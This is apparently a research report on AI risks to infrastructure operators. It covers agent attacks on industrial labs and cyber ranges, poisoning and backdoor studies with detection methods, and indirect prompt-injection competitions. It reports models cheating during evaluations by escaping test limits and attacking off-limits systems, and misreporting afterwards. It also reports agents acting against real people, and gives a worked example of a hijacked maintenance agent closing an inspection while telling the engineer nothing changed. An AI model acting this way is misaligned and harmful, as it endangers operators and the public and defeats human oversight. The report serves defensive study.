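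Booz Allen, a consulting firm and large US government contractor, let AI agents carry out attacks in an isolated OT laboratory. In October 2026 it reported that AI models had met every objective in eight scenarios. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes agents that found their way around industrial systems they had not seen before, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment. One agent went from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

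This is the strongest public evidence that an AI agent can cross from IT to OT and make machinery move. Attackers who got that far at a real utility could probably cause some disruption. However, there were only eight scenarios, and Booz Allen designed them. Moving a machine is also much easier than damaging a plant in a planned way, which is the hardest part of Assante and Lee's second stage.

A test reported at the start of September used real controllers of a type found in water utilities and other industries. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, says that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking them. The work cost about $536 and required lengthy human guidance. The situation is "not disastrous just yet", according to the standfirst of *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

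The $536 presumably covers the use of the model but not the wages of the people who steered it, and a week of a specialist's time would cost several times as much. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy for $168 without human help, but the difference in cost doesn't mean the controller was three times harder to attack. A controller runs unusual software, with far less public documentation for a model to learn from than office systems have, and people supplied some of the missing knowledge in this test. If a model can do the same job without steering in a year's time, that will matter more to utilities than a lower price.

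| Test | Target | Human help during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Simulated control system | None | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | Detailed model of a water plant | Tools built in advance | Three hours instead of weeks, by estimate |
| Frenos | Attack plans only | Information about the target | From 5.2% to about 90%, depending on the model |
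| Booz Allen | OT laboratory with physical equipment | Agents acted themselves | Every objective in eight scenarios |
| Controller test | Real industrial controllers | Long steering | Help with attack strategies, for about $536 |

### How much AI helps less skilled people

In all of these tests, experts gave the agent its goal and tools, which an ordinary criminal may not know how to do. To find out how much AI helps less skilled people, AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to run a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 participants took on a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of them could use AI.

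AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed any of the three full attacks. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

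A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and that 48% of the first group and 30% of the second completed the easiest attack. The 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference would run from about −3 to +39 points. That result would be consistent with AI giving novices no help, but also with it more than doubling their success rate. The finding of "no significant uplift" therefore doesn't prove that AI doesn't help beginners.

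AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack challenge. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", in which AI gives novices basic skills and enough encouragement to keep going, since it did not help as much with every later task. If they are right, AI could increase the number of people who attempt attacks before it increases the number who can finish a hard one. A small utility might then see many more clumsy intrusion attempts, some of which would succeed against old passwords and unpatched software.

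The trial is also out of date. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, all released before the models that first completed AISI's ranges. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and a fifth of all those with AI had to ask at least three more times to get past a refusal. A downloaded open-weight model would probably have refused less often.

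More importantly, the participants did the hacking themselves and asked the AI for help, whereas a user of ARTEX types a goal and lets agents do the work. Repeating the trial with novices who have a framework like ARTEX would give a better estimate of the present threat. AISI's Zero Energy test is not a substitute, because it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### The software around the model

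In an earlier Booz Allen test, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), 18 models each attacked an office network without a framework (special software to help them). The firm scored them using the network's logs, not the models' reports. Four models gained full control of the network at least once. Only Claude Mythos did so in every attempt that began with a stolen login, and it was also the only model to succeed on the harder version, which began without a login.

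Claude Sonnet ranked 15th of the 18 on its own, but did about as well as Claude Mythos once the researchers added an attack harness. This software connects a model to tools and memory and helps it recover from failures. DeepSeek's V4-Flash also got no further than initial access when it worked alone. Yet DeepSeek's Flash models were common on attackers' ARTEX installations, and some ARTEX users got deep into real organisations. The ARTEX framework may have made up for some of the model's weakness, or the targets may have been easier than Booz Allen's network.

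Rankings that consider only the model are therefore a poor guide to which attackers are dangerous. They also go out of date quickly, because a model's score can rise when somebody writes better software for it. AISI uses a fairly simple agent setup and says this understates what the models can do.

### Missing defenders

The largest doubt about the range results is whether they would hold against defenders. On The Last Ones, an agent is not penalized for noisy actions that would set off alarms in a monitored company, and it can fail any number of times. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts if the attempts are independent. At a real company, the first failure might alert the staff, who could then fix the weakness before the second attempt.

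Even a small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose an agent would complete all 32 steps every time if left alone, but defenders have a 5% chance of catching and removing it at each step. It would then finish 0.95^32, or 19%, of its attempts. With a 1% chance per step, it would finish 72%. These detection rates are invented, and some steps are far more likely to be noticed than others, but they show how an agent with a perfect score on a test range without defenders could score low against alert staff.

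Discovering an attack only helps if somebody acts in time. The water company described earlier watches for alerts only in weekday office hours, which leaves gaps of 16 hours on four nights and 64 hours at the weekend. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would fit entirely inside a gap for 4 × 0.6 + 48.6 = 51 of the week's 168 possible starting hours, or 30% of the time. An attack lasting GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would fit 13% of the time. Both figures are much better for the defenders than the 67% chance that a three-hour intrusion would finish unseen. An attack lasting 16 minutes, as in Booz Allen's laboratory, would leave many companies no time to respond even during the day.

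AISI's two older ranges and Booz Allen's 16-minute run began with the attacker already inside the network. This is plausible, because intruders often get into office networks. But the success rates cover only what happens after entry, so the chance of completing a whole attack, including the break-in, would be lower.

### Forbidden shortcuts and interested testers

Models sometimes pass a test by breaking its rules. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task or banned by the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for five models, each tested over 475 runs, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched the web for answers, tried to get round the limits of their test environment, or attacked systems other than the target. In an incident that AISI disclosed in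 August 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

Cheating can make the results too high, depending on the shortcut. Finding a published answer shows nothing about a model's ability to attack a utility, but breaking into a machine that the rules put off limits may show a great deal, since criminals don't follow rules either. When asked afterwards, the models called their action wrong less than half the time, so testers can't rely on a model's own account.

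AISI manually reviews the runs behind its published results. It says no model has yet cheated without being detected, though it would not know about any cases its review missed. Carefully reading a few dozen long runs is still a good safeguard, but this would be much harder to do for the nearly 17,000 tests that Frenos ran.

Most of the testers also have a commercial interest in the results. Frenos sells industrial security, and Booz Allen's August report urged the United States to expand both its offensive and its defensive use of AI, the kind of work the firm does for the government. Anthropic and OpenAI can gain from evidence that their models are powerful, even when that evidence also shows danger. These interests don't make the numbers false, but they make a company more likely to publish an eight-out-of-eight result than a failure, so the published tests may overrepresent successes.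 AISI has no product to sell and published the Cooling Tower failure in April as readily as the successes in May, so its results deserve more weight.

### Why the laboratory and the field can differ

Dragos wrote in May 2026 that current models gave attackers no new abilities against control systems, and that it had not seen AI agents disrupt infrastructure. Within five months, Booz Allen had AI agents moving equipment in a laboratory. Both findings may be correct, although they appear to conflict.

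Some of the gap is due to timing. The attackers tried to get into Monterrey's control system in January. The newest models in AISI's first paper, which came out at about that time, completed an average of fewer than one and a half of the seven steps on Cooling Tower, so laboratory and field results were consistent then. Models first completed Cooling Tower in the same month as Dragos's report, and those in Booz Allen's October test had months more development. Criminals also tend to use cheaper models than the record-setting ones.

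Laboratory tests show what an agent can do when directed at a control system, while Dragos can see only what attackers have chosen to do, and most of those who used AI in 2026 wanted data, passwords or money. Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 intrusions in a year, 50 of the victims have control systems, and the attackers go after the controls in five of those cases. If agents succeeded 30% of the time, as on Cooling Tower, the expected number of successes would be 1.5, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.7^5, or 17%. If defenders cut the success rate to 15%, that chance would rise to 44%. With figures like these, a year without a known case is weak evidence that agents can't attack control systems successfully.

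Another reason for the difference is that attackers seldom understand the industrial process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this as their main obstacle. It also reports that the security company Kaspersky worries attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up in public AI models as industrial firms ask them about OT problems. How serious this is depends on whether developers train on customers' questions, which many business contracts prohibit. But the Monterrey case suggests that models already learn a good deal from public manuals.

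Success rates in a laboratory could understate the danger in one respect. An agent that stops at step five of seven has failed the test, but the same attempt might accidentally disable delicate equipment in a real plant.

Not all attackers need the skills that the ranges test. Help Net Security reports that a group that American agencies believe is linked to Iran has attacked controllers in US government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March 2026. The group exploited no software flaw, because it could reach the controllers and used the manufacturer's legitimate software. People without AI can already attack a utility whose equipment is this exposed.

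## Experiments on corrupted training data and model supply

The agents in those tests had to break into a network, but an operator can also let an attacker in by installing a corrupted model. An attacker can plant text on the web, offer a doctored model for download, corrupt the software that runs a model, or tamper with the data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to suit a model to a particular job.

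A downloaded model consists of code and weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), malicious code hidden in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the first defence against this ordinary malware, but they are little help against poisoned weights, which contain no code. Truong-Le and colleagues found that attackers can also plant backdoors in an agent's tools or in the template that formats its conversations, so clean weights don't guarantee that an agent is safe. Attackers have also compromised real software packages that AI systems depend on.

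### Lower accuracy or a hidden trigger

If an attacker relabels many records of failing pumps as healthy, a fault detector trained on those records will miss more failures, and an engineer who compares its predictions with known outcomes will see its accuracy fall. A backdoor can leave that accuracy unchanged. For example, a detector might ignore faults only when one unusual combination of readings appears. If none of the 10,000 past cases in the acceptance test contains that combination, the detector will score as well as one without the backdoor, and adding more cases that lack the combination will not expose the problem.

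The amount of poison matters differently in the two cases. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures general damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The relative rise roughly follows a power law,

Δ(*ε*) ≈ *c* × *ε*^*a*,

where *ε* is the poisoned share of the training data, and *c* and *a* depend on the model and on how long it trains. An attacker who wants to make a larger model generally worse therefore has to corrupt more text as the training set grows. Researchers used to assume that this was also true of backdoors.

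### The 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British institute for data science and AI. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data.

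The harmless backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Anthropic said the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. A rise in perplexity of 50 after the trigger already means visibly garbled text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

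The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The smallest models normally read 12 billion tokens and the largest read 260 billion, which gives shares of

420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035% and 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%.

The attack still worked when the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of nearly 22. If success had depended on that share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model. Some earlier experiments had assumed that attackers could poison 0.1% of the data, which would have required far more documents.

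| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.0035% | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 | about 155,000 |

A larger training set gives no protection against a backdoor that needs a constant number of poisoned documents, though it would if the backdoor needed a constant percentage. Collecting more of the web also gives attackers more places to plant text. Anthropic points out, however, that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting chosen text into a training set, and that the study did not make this easier.

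Souly and colleagues also tested a second harmless behaviour, making an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. But the leading models of 2026 are far larger than any in the study, and neither behaviour would do much harm to a power company.

### More harmful behaviour and later training

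Developers train a model further before they release it, partly to make it refuse dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues tested the language-switching backdoor against this kind of training, but not the gibberish one. They trained models to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5, where they had planted it through fine-tuning, 50 to 100 corrective examples weakened it greatly but did not remove it. The test favoured the defender because the corrective examples taught the exact opposite of the bad behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write such examples.

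In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choice when given a trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer. When 0.1% of the original training data was poisoned, the backdoor survived all later training on clean data. The poisoned models scored within a point of a clean model on general tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

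The largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was ordinary text that might already be on the target's computer, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant. Both figures count a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. This measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it may make the backdoor look more dependable than it is, because an average success rate of only 8% per attempt could produce a score of 92.7%.

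The attack was much weaker with less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests, again with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run, and 20 times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so neither number is precise. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. The models and triggers differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the "250 documents" result does not carry over to harmful actions by agents. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary-text trigger with so little poison, so it is unclear how much that version needs.

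Getting the poison into the training data is also harder than the number 250 suggests. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders add to web pages, such as a comment, would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and a developer's filters would let through 5.5% of those. The chance of success on a random page is therefore

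0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. That many attempts would also give website owners and developers many opportunities to notice the attack.

They then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Later training on clean conversations removed more of this bias from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend. Their ordinary-text trigger worked on 13.1% of requests in their smallest agent and 92.7% in their largest. The difference may arise because a general bias affects many answers, so later training can correct it, while a backdoor stays dormant during that training. The two studies also tested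 different behaviours and mostly different model sizes, so neither trend reliably predicts results for the much larger models that operators buy.

### Finding and removing backdoors

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a programme on backdoor detection in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches. Statistical checks on a model's weights are fast and work best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. Reconstructing the backdoor's trigger from the model's behaviour takes much more computing but was arguably more successful. The weight checks should suit the small fault detectors that many plants use, if a plant can find comparable models. Reese and colleagues regard the traditional methods as obsolete for large language models, because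 there are too many possible inputs to search.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search for the trigger of a backdoor in a language model. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then checks whether any recurring phrase changes the model's internal activity as a trigger would. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, since part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. Microsoft tested it on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and in its announcement described the false-alarm rate as low without giving a number. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. It needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach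 only through an online service.

Not every backdoor leaves such clear traces. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary requests, then looks for requests on which the two still differ. They ranked 518 groups of requests this way for each of eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups fill the top ten places in the right order, the rankings scored between 0.30 and 0.80, while random orderings averaged about 0.01 to 0.02. However, some group will come first even when the model is clean, so a person still has to judge whether there is a backdoor. The method also depends on the requests tested including something close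 to the trigger.

If backdoors are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even when it catches most backdoors. Suppose one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoors but flags 5% of clean models. Scanning 1,000 models would produce about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct. These rates are invented. An operator would need the real ones to judge how likely an alarm is to be correct.

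It can also be unclear whether an alarm is false. Reese and colleagues found that models develop "natural" trojans without any attacker, by learning a misleading shortcut such as associating cows with grass. A fault detector trained at a plant where every failure happened in one building might learn to ignore faults in the others. An attacker could exploit that flaw, so a scanner that flagged it would have found something worth fixing, even though nobody planted it.

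Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because known methods reduce the danger but can't guarantee that nothing remains. *LLM Forensics* (2026) helps explain why. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, researchers who knew the triggers found internal features that identified triggered text almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the resulting behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor. Switching off some other features did suppress it. More generally, Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 pairings of an attack on agents with a proposed safeguard, and 382 of them had never been evaluated.

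### Buying a model

A utility that buys a language model usually can't inspect the training data, and if the model runs on the supplier's computers, it can't inspect the weights either. Its acceptance tests can show whether the model does the job, but would reveal a backdoor only by luck. The utility therefore has to rely largely on the developer's assurances, as most British financial firms already do.

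That is less alarming for a model from a major developer than for an anonymous download. Someone who plants text on the web doesn't know whether it will pass the developer's filters, whether the backdoor will survive later training, or which companies will use the model. An attacker interested in a particular water company has easier ways to break in. But a poisoned popular model could reach many customers at once, like any compromised shared supplier. Someone who uploads a doctored model avoids most of this uncertainty because they control the finished weights, so an operator should get open-weight models from the original developer and check that the files match the originals.

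Because nobody can guarantee clean training data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Such a check works whatever the trigger is, but only if it recognises the action as harmful.

A model can also change after it has passed its tests. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning activates a backdoor. An operator that fine-tunes a downloaded model for its own work would therefore have to test it again.

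### Fine-tuning on maintenance logs

An operator who fine-tunes a model on its own maintenance logs knows where the data came from, but technicians, contractors and suppliers may all have written parts of it. A small amount of bad data could be enough to plant a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch languages, the backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the training set included 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether it had 1,000 examples in total or 100,000. In a log of 100,000 entries, 90 would be less than 0.1%, so someone reading a random sample of a few hundred would be unlikely to find one.

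Adding clean records to poisoned training data is not a reliable remedy. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a small model that reads handwritten digits learned a backdoor only after the researchers added clean examples to the poisoned ones. Screening the data may fail too. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that got past even unrealistically strong checks on the dataset and worked across different families of models.

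Souly and colleagues almost eliminated a backdoor from a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on clean examples after the poisoned ones, but they needed up to 100,000 clean examples. Few plants are likely to have that many records they can verify as clean.

These experiments used questions and answers or images, so the numbers may not apply to maintenance logs. A dishonest contractor would also have to know that the company planned to train a model on the log. Careless entries are probably a more common problem than poisoned ones. An operator can catch much of the damage from careless entries by testing the model on trusted records kept out of training, but that test would not expose a backdoor.

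### The absence of a traced incident

No public report appears to trace an incident at an infrastructure operator to poisoned training data or a backdoored model. Reese and colleagues call the threat real but illustrate it with a hypothetical example, in which intruders put a hidden trigger in their traffic so that an AI intrusion detector ignores it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted text to a finished model that misbehaves.

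This absence is weaker evidence than the absence of a known blackout caused by an AI agent, because a backdoor has no noticeable effect until it is triggered, and even then the result may look like an ordinary model error. Few operators would have the tools or access to tell the difference. Still, attackers in 2026 had little reason to poison a model and wait for someone to install it when stolen passwords and known software flaws could get them into a network within hours.

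## Experiments on hostile instructions given to working agents

Indirect prompt injection targets a finished model through material it reads, such as an email, so the attacker doesn't need to corrupt its training. Companies and government institutes have tested it with hundreds of thousands of attempts on commercial models, so its success rates are much better known than those of backdoors. Success rates vary widely with the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, includes tests in which an older model, Claude Opus 5, followed 0.4% of a fixed set of hostile instructions. In a separate coding test, it followed 91% of the hostile instructions from a program that had practised on the same scenarios.

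### One stream of text

Software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the output of the agent's tools into one sequence of tokens, which the language model then processes. Labels show where each part begins, and developers train models to give standing instructions more weight than text from a web page. But the labels are also tokens, and the preference is a learned tendency. Nothing enforces it the way an operating system blocks a user who lacks permission to open a file.

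Programmers largely fixed the similar flaw in databases by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as commands. This separation is much harder with an agent, because people want it to act on what it reads. An agent that helps with repairs, for example, has to follow the instructions in a repair manual.

Suppose an engineer at the water company asks the maintenance agent whether a supplier's new manual changes how often a pump needs inspection. The manual contains an instruction, added by an attacker, to mark the pump's next inspection as done. Once the agent opens the manual, the model has to choose its next step from text that contains both the engineer's request and the attacker's. If it treats the attacker's instruction as part of its job, it calls the work-order tool, which closes the inspection because the agent has permission to do that. The agent then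 correctly tells the engineer that the inspection interval has not changed.

The attacker never logged in to anything, and the agent acted as a confused deputy. Closing a work order is a normal part of the agent's job, so a monitor that looked for unusual actions would probably miss it. The engineer could find the action in the agent's log, but Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that such logs are too long and complex for people to check effectively.

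### Early tests

In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the hardest models to hijack. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated settings from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, in which an agent comes across a hostile instruction while doing a legitimate task. The best of AgentDojo's own attacks worked 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and AISI then wrote attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others. The best of these worked 81% of the time. The new attacks, designed for one setting, also succeeded in the other three.

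CAISI warned against relying on average success rates because they combine attacks of different severity. Five hostile tasks had an average success rate of 57%, but one was sending a harmless email to a stranger and another was running a malicious program.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition in which people made 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3%, succeeded.

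### The 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that covered a wider range of scenarios and newer models, though most of the models dated from 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI, ran it with AISI, CAISI and several developers. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded, again about 3%. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply.

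Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools such as email and shopping systems, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. A utility's maintenance agent would mostly belong to the first group. Dziemian and colleagues list no utilities among their settings. The setting closest to physical equipment was home automation, where attackers tried to make an agent operate a garage door.

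Participants could see the conversation before the hostile text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Someone attacking a water company from outside would know neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. These conditions support that view, but the rates average over all participants. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, and a utility might face an attacker like them.

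More capable models were not reliably safer. Capability, measured by scores on a science exam, had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with the success rate of attacks (*r* = −0.31). The success rate depended more on who developed the model. The open-weight models in the competition were generally easier to hijack, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* cites an earlier evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than leading American ones. An operator who wants an open-weight model should therefore check its resistance to attack separately from its capability.

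After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attack developed to beat a strong model may therefore work at many companies, including those that use models from different suppliers.

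### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan repeated the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, and has turned successful attacks into a benchmark. Models' scores on it have improved quickly. In September, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of beating Claude Fable 5.1. The chance was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

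Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but Anthropic chose to publish these comparisons. The scores also depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. In July, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted a 15-attempt figure of 2.0% for Opus 5 in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. By September the figure was 4.8%, Anthropic's report covered 670 more attacks, and a safety filter was passing some requests to an older model.

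A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a model's weaknesses, so Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Gray Swan has since built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reason before they answer. The filter is a program that checks tool results for hostile instructions before the model acts on them.

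| Model | Older Shade | Older Shade, with filter | Newer Shade | Newer Shade, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but was far less safe than Fable 5.1 against the newer one, so a buyer who relied on the first result would have ranked them incorrectly.

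In the Fable 5.1 tests, another of Anthropic's filters passed requests that looked like help with hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the newer Shade came through that older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the redirected attacks, because the filter may have removed those most likely to work. The results do show that a filter meant to prevent help with hacking can make an agent more vulnerable to hostile instructions.

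Anthropic considers Shade's advantages unrealistic, since real attackers do not know the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. However, many companies use the same few agent products, and an attacker can buy one and practise on it in private.

### A hundred attempts

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

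*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With *p* = 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%.

Measured results for repeated attempts are usually lower than the formula predicts. The first three rows below come from Anthropic's September figures, and the last comes from the chart that Schneier discussed in July.

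| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates success because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. In an extreme case, if an attack always works in one situation out of 100 and never in the rest, its average success rate is 1%, but repeating it in any of the other 99 situations will never succeed. When CAISI repeated its five hostile tasks 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to only 80%, whereas 25 independent attempts at 57% would have made success practically certain. In February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6. On a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time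 with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

The formula can also give too low an estimate, because people learn from failure. If an attacker starts at 1% and doubles the success rate after every 25 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 98%. In the 2026 competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants as a group didn't improve this much. But for several models, successes came faster once someone found a method that others could reuse or that the same person could use again elsewhere.

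Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low attack success rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. However, the rate applies only to hostile inputs, and a water company might receive very few. At one a week, 100 attempts would take nearly two years. An attacker could make 100 attempts in a minute by sending the same message to 100 companies, but the results would be far from independent if the companies use the same model. Most such messages would fail at every company, while an occasional good one might work at many of them at once.

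### Memory, tool descriptions and other agents

In the 2026 competition, the agent had one turn to read the hostile text and act on it, so the competition's success rates leave out attacks that take effect later.

Memory makes this delay possible. If the hostile passage in the pump manual led the agent to save a false note, deleting the manual would not remove the note. By the time the agent used it, the note would look like part of the company's own records, and an investigator would need to know its source to trace it. The attacker also gets another chance each time the agent retrieves the note. Cleaning up requires searching the memory for everything the agent saved after reading the hostile document and anything it later based on those notes.

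Software normally adds tool descriptions to the text stream to list the tools available to the model, so they reach it without anyone sending a message. A misleading description can steer an agent to the wrong tool, and Truong-Le and colleagues note that it can also affect the values the agent passes to a tool. The maintenance agent might use its ordinary purchasing tool but order 100 seals instead of ten, which would look like a simple mistake.

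Hostile text can spread when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Suppose each hijacked agent passes the text to *m* others, and each of those has a chance *q* of being hijacked in turn. The average number of new victims per hijacked agent is

*R* = *m* × *q*.

If *R* is below 1, the attack tends to die out. If an agent has three contacts and the attack has a 10% chance (*q*) of spreading to each, *R* is 0.3, and an attack that starts with one agent reaches about 1.4 agents on average, including the first. If *q* is 50%, *R* is 1.5 and the attack can keep spreading until it runs out of agents.

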